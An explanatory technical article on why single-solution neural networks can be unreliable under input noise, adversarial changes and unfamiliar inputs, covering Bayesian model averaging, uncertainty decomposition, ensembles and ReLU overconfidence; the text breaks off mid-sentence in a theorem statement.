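# Why single-solution neural networks can be unreliable under noise and unfamiliar inputs, and what multimodal posteriors add

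## What does a network trained to a single solution leave out?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten classes. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of known examples. It normally ends with one setting of the weights, called a point estimate, which later users treat as if it were certain. Many other settings usually fit the same examples about as well, but they may give different outputs for an input outside those examples.

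A Bayesian approach uses the training examples to assign a probability to every setting of the network's weights. This distribution is called the posterior, and the approach predicts by averaging over all the settings, weighted by probability. A neural network's posterior tends to have several separate peaks, or modes, and ordinary training ends near one of them. Advocates of averaging argue that a single solution is unreliable on noisy or unfamiliar inputs, and that combining several modes works better.

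### One setting of the weights

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a probability model: for an input $x$ and weights $w$ it gives every possible answer $y$ a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$. Let the training data be $\mathcal D=\{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\}$, with the answers independent of one another given the inputs. The likelihood of a setting $w$ is the probability it gives to all the training answers together, and maximum likelihood estimation picks the setting for which this is largest:

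$$p(\mathcal D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w),\qquad w_{\text{ML}}=\arg\max_w\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum.

The common training losses are negative log-likelihoods. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit; the softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which makes them probabilities. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In regression, where the answer is a number, suppose that $y$ equals the network's output $f(x;w)$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

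$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;w)\bigr)^2-\frac n2\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The weights appear only in the first term, so the weights with the highest likelihood are those that minimize the sum of squared errors. Fitting a network by least squares is therefore maximum likelihood estimation with Gaussian noise.

A prior, $p(w)$, is a probability density over the weights before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior:

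$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP, is the setting with the highest posterior density. The denominator is the same number for every $w$ and drops out of the search, which is convenient, because for a network of practical size it is an integral over thousands or millions of dimensions. What remains is

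$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)+\log p(w)\bigr].$$

Now let the prior give each weight $w_j$ an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, so that $\log p(w)$ equals $-\sum_j w_j^2/(2\tau^2)$ plus a constant. In the regression case, multiplying the objective by $-2\sigma^2$ and dropping constants gives

$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\min_w\Bigl[\sum_i\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;w)\bigr)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2\Bigr].$$

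The second sum is weight decay, a penalty used to keep weights small and stop the network from fitting noise in the training data. A narrower prior means a stronger penalty. Training with weight decay is therefore an attempt to find the MAP estimate, though gradient descent can stop at a lower peak of the posterior.

MAP estimation uses a prior and Bayes' rule, but Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, does not call it Bayesian because it still relies on a single parameter setting. An example in *Calibrated and uncertain?* by Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) shows how this differs from averaging over the posterior. An event with unknown probability $\nu$ occurs in the only trial observed. The likelihood is $\nu$, which is largest at $\nu=1$. A flat prior on $[0,1]$ does not move that peak, so maximum likelihood and MAP both predict that the event will happen every time.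 With the same data and prior, the posterior density is $2\nu$, and averaging over it gives the event a probability of $\int_0^1 2\nu^2\,d\nu=2/3$.

### The average over all settings

For a network the average runs over the weights. The sum and product rules of probability give

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

Every setting makes its own prediction for $x$, and each prediction counts in proportion to the posterior probability of its setting. This is Bayesian model averaging. A point estimate fits into the same formula: replace the posterior with an infinitely narrow spike at one setting $\hat w$, the Dirac delta $\delta(w-\hat w)$, and the integral returns the prediction of that setting alone,

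$$\int p(y\mid x,w)\,\delta(w-\hat w)\,dw=p(y\mid x,\hat w).$$

Wilson describes ordinary training as Bayesian inference with a very crude approximate posterior. Averaging over the true posterior changes predictions very little if the data determine the weights so well that the posterior is concentrated near one setting, or if all the settings it covers make the same prediction. Wilson argues that neural networks usually meet neither condition, because the data underspecify them and settings with almost the same loss make meaningfully different predictions on test inputs. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds can vary between inputs to the same network, because settings that agree on every training example can disagree on other inputs.

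Nobody can compute the integral for a large network, so researchers replace it with a plain average of $N$ predictions. The predictions come either from weights sampled from an approximate posterior or from separately trained networks (a deep ensemble).

### Two parts of predictive uncertainty

A network trained to a single solution leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and would shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as measurement noise, and would remain however much data was collected. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) separates the two, using variance and entropy as alternative measures of uncertainty.

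Take variance first, at a fixed input $x$. Let $\mu(w)$ and $s^2(w)$ be the mean and variance of the answer under weights $w$. The mean of $y^2$ under those weights is $s^2(w)+\mu(w)^2$. Average this over the posterior, subtract the square of the overall mean, and the result is the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_w\bigl[s^2(w)+\mu(w)^2\bigr]-\bigl(\mathbb E_w[\mu(w)]\bigr)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E_w[s^2(w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\bigl(\mu(w)\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

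The first term is the average noise variance across settings, and the second is how much their predicted means vary. Under a spike, the first term becomes $s^2(\hat w)$. It remains if the network has an output for the noise variance or the modeller supplies one, but it is then a single network's estimate and may be wrong. The second term becomes the variance of a constant, which is zero for every input, however few examples there were. A figure in the textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) shows both cases for a small regression problem with noise variance 0.1. The MAP interval has a half-width of $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32, at every input, and the interval from the full posterior is wider.

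A single network can still have a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, such as one that measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate some of these detectors on par with deep ensembles at this task. The zero above concerns the predictive distribution $p(y\mid x,\hat w)$, while these detectors use other information.

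For classifiers the matching quantity is Shannon entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when $C$ classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Write $p_w$ for the class probabilities under weights $w$ and $\bar p$ for their posterior average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_w[H(p_w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_w\Bigl[\sum_c p_w(c)\log\frac{p_w(c)}{\bar p(c)}\Bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

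This follows from splitting the logarithm of the ratio in two. The part with $\log p_w$ cancels the aleatoric term, and the part with $\log\bar p$ averages to $H(\bar p)$, because the mean of $p_w$ is $\bar p$. The epistemic term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of distance between distributions, of the individual predictions from their mean. It also equals the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much learning the true answer would reduce uncertainty about $w$ on average. With a spike, $p_w$ and $\bar p$ coincide, so the term is zero. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make this an axiom for any measure of epistemic uncertainty.

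Depeweg and colleagues tried the entropy split on a toy problem where the right answer is visible by eye. The problem was a curve with uneven noise, $y=7\sin x+3\,|\cos(x/2)|\,\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ standard Gaussian. They drew 750 inputs in three clumps around $-4$, $0$ and $4$, and fitted a small network with an approximate posterior. The epistemic term rose in the gaps between the clumps, where examples were scarce, but total uncertainty did not single out the gaps. When the researchers used the epistemic term to select further points to label, the average log probability of test answers after 150 rounds was $-1.79$, better than the $-1.92$ they got using total uncertainty.

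### Two networks and one new input

Suppose two networks, A and B, fit the training data equally well, and each gets half of the posterior weight. On a new input, A gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.05. The last two columns show the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

| | Probability of class 1 | Entropy (nats) | Log score if class 1 is true | Log score if class 0 is true |
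|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99 | 0.056 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| Network B | 0.05 | 0.199 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| Equal average | 0.52 | 0.692 | −0.65 | −0.73 |

The total entropy of the average prediction is 0.692 nats, just under the two-class maximum of $\log 2=0.693$. The aleatoric part is the mean of the two networks' own entropies, 0.127 nats. The remaining 0.565 nats, about four fifths of the total, is epistemic. With the classes coded as 0 and 1, the variance splits similarly. The total is $0.52\times0.48=0.2496$, of which 0.0287 is aleatoric and 0.2209 is epistemic.

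Someone who trained only network A sees a near-certain prediction with an entropy of 0.056 nats. They can't tell from that output that network B, which is equally good, gives the opposite answer, class 0, with a confidence of 0.95. A different random start might have produced B instead.

Whichever class is true, one of the two networks scores better than the averaged prediction, but averaging avoids the score of −4.61. The averaged prediction also beats the mean of the two individual scores in either case, −0.65 against −1.50 and −0.73 against −2.33. This must happen because the logarithm is concave (Jensen's inequality). So a user who can't tell which network to trust gains from averaging, while a user with good reason to prefer A may well lose by it.

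On another input, perhaps a blurred image, both networks might give 0.52. The average and the total entropy are the same as before, but all 0.692 nats are now aleatoric, so the two inputs can't be distinguished by total uncertainty alone. A single network need not be overconfident, since one that gave 0.52 on the disputed input would predict as well as the average does. Its output would leave out only that the uncertainty came from a shortage of data, which someone deciding whether to collect more would want to know.

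### How far to trust the split

The 0.127 nats is an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. The true value is 0.056 if A is right and 0.199 if B is right, and it could be anything up to 0.693 if both are wrong. Wimmer and colleagues note that the average entropy is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, since it depends on the beliefs that are in doubt. They also object to how the epistemic term ranks states of ignorance. If all values of the class probability between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, a common picture of knowing nothing, the epistemic term is only 0.193 nats. If the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds, the term is 0.693, although this second state rules out far more. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the aleatoric and epistemic terms estimate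 the uncertainty that endless data would leave and remove, respectively, and that these estimates can be far off with finite data.

A small ensemble also limits how large the epistemic term can be. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with $N$ networks and $C$ classes, the term cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of the two numbers. The paper also finds that when the networks are very confident, the aleatoric term must be larger than the epistemic term. For example, if one network gives class 1 a probability of 1 and another gives it 0.99, the aleatoric term is 0.028 nats and the epistemic term is 0.0035. In the paper's image-classification experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20 per cent for the largest networks, so a low epistemic term from a few large networks is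 weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark that found rank correlations of at least 0.88 between them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Later work qualifies that finding, and the correlation seems to depend on whether the network was pretrained. In one comparison, it was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

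Whether variation counts as random depends on the choice of model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die, whose roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw. A richer model would make the same variation learnable. They also list sources of epistemic uncertainty that a posterior over one network's weights does not include. The true relation may lie outside what the network's design can represent, or it may differ between the training data and the setting where the network is used. Averaging over every mode of the posterior would not address either problem.

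### Measures of a good prediction

Experiments compare predictions on a test set of $n$ inputs that played no part in training. The log predictive density is the average log probability of the true answers,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\mathcal D),$$

and higher is better. Many papers report its negative, the negative log-likelihood or NLL, for which lower is better. It punishes confident errors without limit: one answer with probability zero makes the score infinitely bad. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened,

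$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(p(c\mid x_i,\mathcal D)-\mathbf 1\{y_i=c\}\bigr)^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{y_i=c\}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2, lower being better, so a single disaster weighs less. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

Calibration is a narrower virtue. Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to its preferred class, and a calibrated classifier is right on 80 per cent of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the test inputs into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

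$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. A useless classifier can also have a low error, since one that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies is well calibrated.

For unfamiliar inputs, researchers test whether an uncertainty score separates them from familiar ones. The score may be low confidence, total entropy or the epistemic term. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can have an excellent AUROC even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several measures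 together, because good calibration on familiar inputs only weakly predicts behaviour after the inputs change.

### Three claims about point estimates

*Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields, 2024), which predicts stresses inside composite materials, repeats three criticisms of point estimates from earlier literature: they are sensitive to noise, they are unreliable on inputs outside the training distribution, and they can give inconsistent predictions when the posterior has several modes, of which a MAP estimate represents only one. The algebra above shows that an epistemic term is missing. It doesn't prove any of these criticisms, or show how large the term is on a given input or whether an average that is practical to compute would recover it. It gives the least support to the claim about noise, since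 a term missing from the predictive variance doesn't determine how steeply a network's output changes with its input. The evidence on confidence is mixed. Grefsrud and colleagues cite studies that found single networks badly calibrated and others that found them reasonably well calibrated. In their own tests of six methods on synthetic data, calibration was reasonable throughout, but none of the deep-learning methods, including neural network ensembles, gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training examples.

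## Why can noise in the input upset a single network?

Noise can affect a network through its training labels or through the inputs it receives later. Label noise does little harm when examples are plentiful. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that with unlimited data, a flexible enough network trained by least squares outputs the average label for each input, so random errors in the labels cancel. With a finite training set, such a network can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Suppose a two-class problem has clear-cut classes, but one label in ten is wrong at random. The best prediction then gives the more likely label a probability of 0.9, but a network that has memorised its training set gives every training label a probability near 1.

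When people say that point estimates are sensitive to noise, they usually mean noise in the inputs. For example, a network may change its answer when a photograph is grainy, even though a person can still see the object clearly. This happens more easily when the network's output changes steeply with its input.

### How far noise moves the logit

In a two-class problem, let $f(x)$ be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0. The network gives class 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, so it predicts class 1 whenever $f(x)$ is positive. Now add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, to each coordinate of $x$, such as each pixel value of an image. If the noise $\epsilon$ is small, $f$ is nearly linear around $x$:

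$$f(x+\epsilon)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^\top\epsilon .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the slope of $f$ along each coordinate. The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance

$$s^2\sum_j\Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Bigr)^2=s^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

The noise therefore moves the logit by a random amount with standard deviation $s\|\nabla f(x)\|$. The predicted class flips if this movement carries the logit past zero, which happens with probability

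$$P(\text{flip})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|f(x)|}{s\,\|\nabla f(x)\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the logit is 2 and the gradient norm is 10, noise with $s=0.1$ moves the logit with a standard deviation of 1. The prediction flips if the logit falls by more than two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2 per cent. At $s=0.3$ the standard deviation is 3, and the probability rises to $\Phi(-0.67)$, about 25 per cent.

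Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extend this to any number of classes. Each rival class has its own ratio of margin to slope, and a multivariate normal distribution combines the ratios without counting the same flip twice. The result is exact for a linear classifier. For real networks, it is most accurate when the noise is small. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, the formula took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while classifying thousands of noisy copies of each image took an hour and 41 minutes.

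### What the confidence leaves out

A logit of 2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. The confidence depends only on $f(x)$, but the risk of a flip also depends on the gradient. A second input with the same logit and a gradient norm of 1 also gets a confidence of 0.88, yet noise with $s=0.3$ would almost never flip the prediction. Rescaling the logits doesn't help. Multiplying them all by three raises the confidence to 0.998, but it also triples the gradient, so the probability of a flip stays at 25 per cent.

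The user may see only the noisy input and the network's confidence. In the example with $s=0.3$, the noisy logit is below $-2$ about 9 per cent of the time, which means a confidence of at least 0.88 in the wrong class. These cases make up more than a third of the flipped predictions.

Han and colleagues also tested softmax confidence as an estimate of the probability that a prediction stays the same under noise, and it did poorly. It matched the true probability at low noise levels only because both were near one for most images, and it did not change as the noise increased. The images whose predictions were most likely to change tended to show an object close in colour to its background.

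Someone who can inspect the network can still estimate its sensitivity to noise from that network alone, because computing the gradient takes only one extra pass through the same weights. But with a single solution, there is no other network whose errors under noise might cancel its own.

### What averaging does to the slope

Suppose that $M$ networks have the same logit at $x$, that their input gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$ have the same norm $G$, and that the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is $\rho$. The average of their logits has the average gradient, whose squared norm is

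$$\Bigl\|\frac1M\sum_i g_i\Bigr\|^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\bigl(MG^2+M(M-1)\rho\,G^2\bigr)=G^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Bigr).$$

Averaging therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the logit under noise by $\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/M}$. With ten networks and $\rho=0.2$, the factor is 0.53, so the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1.59 and the probability of a flip falls from 25 per cent to about 10 per cent. If $\rho=1$, all the networks respond to noise in the same way, and averaging does not reduce the standard deviation.

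| Cosine between gradients | 1 network | 3 networks | 10 networks | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 21% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The table gives the probability of a flip at $s=0.3$. When the networks' gradients share a direction, adding more networks soon stops lowering this probability. Lowering it further would require networks with less similar gradients.

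This calculation averages logits, whereas Bayesian model averaging averages probabilities. The same cancellation occurs with probabilities, but each network's gradient is weighted in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its probability for class 1, so the networks nearest to 0.5 have the most influence. The calculation also assumes that the networks are no steeper than the one they replace. Samples from a nearly exact posterior can violate this assumption, and they sometimes do worse than MAP on noisy images. Averaging only makes the prediction more consistent, so if the networks' average is wrong on the clean image, it will be wrong more consistently on noisy versions.

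*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) derived the same factor from the correlation between networks' logits and compared its model with 50 small image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The fit was excellent at $s=0.25$ and looser at $s=1$, where the networks were no longer close to linear over the range of the noise.

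They applied this to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. The method certifies how far the original input can move in any direction without changing the vote, and this distance grows with the size of the majority. On CIFAR-10 with $s=0.5$, averaging ten networks raised the average certified distance from 0.535 to 0.648, and the share of images with a correct, certified vote from 65.8 to 69.0 per cent. Three to five networks gave most of the improvement, as expected from the formula. Three 20-layer networks together beat one 110-layer network with more than twice their combined parameters. All the networks had trained on noisy images, so averaging improved on the results of noise training alone.

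### Scores on corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies standard distortions to test photographs from the thousand-class ImageNet collection. *BIRD* (2025) lists 19 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression. Applying the same distortions to CIFAR-10 produces CIFAR-10-C, and papers commonly report 15 of the types.

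Some papers report plain accuracy and others the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption $c$, the latter adds up a model's error rates $E_{c,v}$ over the severities $v$ and divides by the same sum for a reference model:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_v E_{c,v}}{\sum_v E^{\text{ref}}_{c,v}} .$$

The mean of $\text{CE}_c$ over all types is the score, and lower is better.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative corruption robustness between AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in image recognition in 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet designs that followed. The later networks were better at classifying clean photographs but not much better at withstanding damage to them.

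Recent tests still show large losses under noise. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), a classifier that works through human-readable concepts had an error rate on CIFAR-10-C of 24 per cent under changed brightness, 46 per cent under Gaussian noise and 55 per cent under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Its average error rate over 15 corruptions was 36 per cent. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used 2021 model that learned to match images with captions, averaged 25.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0 per cent under changed brightness and 13.0 per cent under Gaussian noise. Two methods that adapt the model during testing raised the average by at most 0.6 points, and one of them lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise to 9.6 per cent.

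Newer models that answer questions about images make fewer errors, but progress is uneven. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested several under 49 types of corruption. The lowest error on one set of questions was 62.9 per cent of the reference model's, and on a harder set it was 85.0 per cent. Part of this lead can come from higher accuracy on clean images, since the score compares total errors.

Not every error on a corrupted image means that the network is too sensitive. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hides the object. At severity 4, it found that only Gaussian noise and shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, consistently lowered CLIP's accuracy across versions of the model. The formula describes these two corruptions best. Fog or blur changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so its effect on the logit need not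 average to zero, and several networks may well make the same mistake.

These scores show that single networks lose accuracy on noisy inputs. Showing that having only one solution causes this loss would require comparing single and averaged networks on the same corrupted images.

### Training with noise

A network can become less sensitive without any posterior if it trains on noisy copies of its inputs. Bishop worked out what this does to the solution. Take a network with one output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and squared error, and add noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ to the input. Expanding $y(x+\epsilon)$ to second order and averaging over the noise gives

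$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(y(x+\epsilon)-t\bigr)^2\Bigr]\approx\tfrac12\bigl(y(x)-t\bigr)^2+\frac{s^2}{2}\Bigl[\|\nabla y(x)\|^2+\bigl(y(x)-t\bigr)\nabla^2y(x)\Bigr],$$

where $\nabla^2y$ is the sum of the second derivatives. Terms linear in the noise vanish because its mean is zero.

The last term can be negative, but it drops out at order $s^2$ when data are plentiful. The function that minimizes the whole expression then differs from the average target at each $x$ only by an amount of order $s^2$, so $y(x)-t$ is very small when averaged over the targets. This leaves the ordinary error plus $\frac{s^2}{2}\|\nabla y(x)\|^2$, which penalizes steep slopes. Training with a little noise is therefore equivalent to training on clean inputs with a smoothness penalty.

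For a two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy, the penalty in terms of the logit $f$ and the probability $y$ becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,y(x)\bigl(1-y(x)\bigr)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

This is the same gradient norm that sets the probability of a flip. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty is strongest near the boundary between the classes, where a small change in the input can flip the predicted class.

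In the worked example, a penalty that reduced one network's gradient norm from 10 to 5.3 but left the logit at 2 would lower the probability of a flip to 10 per cent. Averaging ten networks with $\rho=0.2$ achieves the same, but takes ten times the computation per prediction. A strong penalty can also flatten slopes that the network needs to tell the classes apart, so the logit may shrink too. Bishop's equivalence holds only for small noise, and a network trained on one kind of noise is not guaranteed to resist another. The equivalence still weakens the claim that point estimates are inherently sensitive to noise, since a network trained with noise is a single setting of the weights.

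### Worst-case noise

Random noise is spread over every direction of the input space, and few of those directions have much effect on the network's output. An adversary can put the whole change into the direction that moves the logit fastest. In the worked example, with a logit of 2 and a gradient norm of 10, a change of length $2/10=0.2$ along the gradient is enough to flip the answer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise with $s=0.1$ has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.5$, yet it flips the answer only 2 per cent of the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the distance to the class boundary to change the answer, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

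Averaging shrinks the gradient by the same factor for an adversary as for random noise. With ten networks and $\rho=0.2$, the length an adversary needs rises from 0.2 to 0.38, still far below 5.5. Averaging would be a strong defence only if the gradients cancelled almost completely.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the gradients of the loss with respect to the input cancel when averaged over the exact posterior. The inputs that can occur typically form a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Given unlimited data, a large enough and fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on that surface, so any gradient there must point away from it. For a network with gradient $v$ at a point on the surface, Carbone and colleagues construct another that agrees with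 it on the surface but has gradient $-v$. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have equal posterior density. Their opposite gradients cancel in the posterior average, which leaves an adversary who relies on that average with no direction to follow.

The theorem holds only with unlimited data, a network with enough capacity to represent every such counterpart, an uninformative prior and the true posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous test of how close a real network is to this limit. A zero gradient also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and an adversary can move the input further than that.

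Their experiments seemed to support the theory. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and drew weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive sampling method that in the limit draws from the exact posterior. The average gradient shrank as they added samples, and the averaged network classified 97 per cent of the images correctly after a gradient-based attack. Random changes of the same size to every pixel lowered accuracy further, to 85 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that the gradient had become useless to an attacker. The result also calls for caution, because a search for the worst change should do at least as much damage as a random one. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), extended the theory through infinitely wide networks and reported robustness to attacks that use no gradients.

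In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the code behind the earlier results and found errors that had weakened the attacks. The code applied the softmax function twice, and very large logits made many gradients vanish numerically. The attacks also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although their target was the networks' averaged prediction. With these errors corrected, the HMC network's accuracy under attack was 2.2 per cent instead of 97 per cent, while its accuracy on clean images was 95.9 per cent.

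They then trained their own networks and compared them with ordinary ones of the same design:

| | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, single network | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, single network | 92.3% | 8.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between Bayesian and single networks at these or weaker attack strengths. They cite a 2021 comparison by Blaas that reached the same conclusion with HMC.

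Uncertainty also failed to reveal the attacks reliably. In one test, each Bayesian network rejected its most uncertain inputs from an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and its accuracy was averaged over all rejection rates. Rejecting at random would score 50 per cent and perfect detection 87.5. Against an attack aimed at both the answer and the uncertainty, HMC scored 60 per cent on MNIST and 41 on Fashion-MNIST, and approximations to the posterior that need less computation scored below 30 on both. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's maximum change per pixel did almost no harm in the same test, so resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to an adversary.

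Feng and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion fails for networks of practical size, even with the most faithful sampling available, though they do not dispute the theorem in its infinite limit. The gradients of such networks therefore can't be cancelling nearly as well as the theory requires.

Ordinary ensembles have the same weakness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) built worst-case input changes against one ensemble of five networks and applied them to another, trained separately on CIFAR-10. The second ensemble's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 8.6 per cent, so the two must have shared many of their weak directions. The paper then added a training penalty on the cosine between the members' gradients ($\rho$ in the formula above). Accuracy under the most damaging attack rose to 50.0 per cent, but accuracy on clean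 images fell to 84.0 per cent. When the changes were three times as large, the new ensemble's accuracy was only 11.7 per cent.

Later Bayesian work builds protection into the training objective. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats the ordinary Bayesian network as the undefended baseline. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with one based on the worst-case loss and finds the resulting posterior consistently more robust than the standard one. The standard posterior in linear regression with a Gaussian prior has a single peak, so the improvement came from changing the loss and did not require several modes.

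## Why does a network grow more confident far from its training data?

Noise and adversarial changes leave an input close to the original, but other inputs lie far from every training example. Training provides no evidence about these distant inputs, so a classifier should give each of its $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a large family of networks, confidence instead approaches 1 as the input moves away in almost any direction.

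### A function made of affine pieces

The family consists of networks whose hidden units apply the rectified linear function, or ReLU, $\max(0,t)$. A unit passes a positive value on unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. The whole network then does the same, so its logits are

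$$f(x)=Vx+a,$$

where $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. A function of this form is called affine. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern make up one region of the input space, and the network is affine within it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside, because each unit's on-off condition keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary.

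Convolutions, skip connections and max pooling preserve this structure. Batch normalization, a common rescaling of internal values, also preserves it because it uses fixed constants after training.

### The theorem and its proof

Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $c$. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

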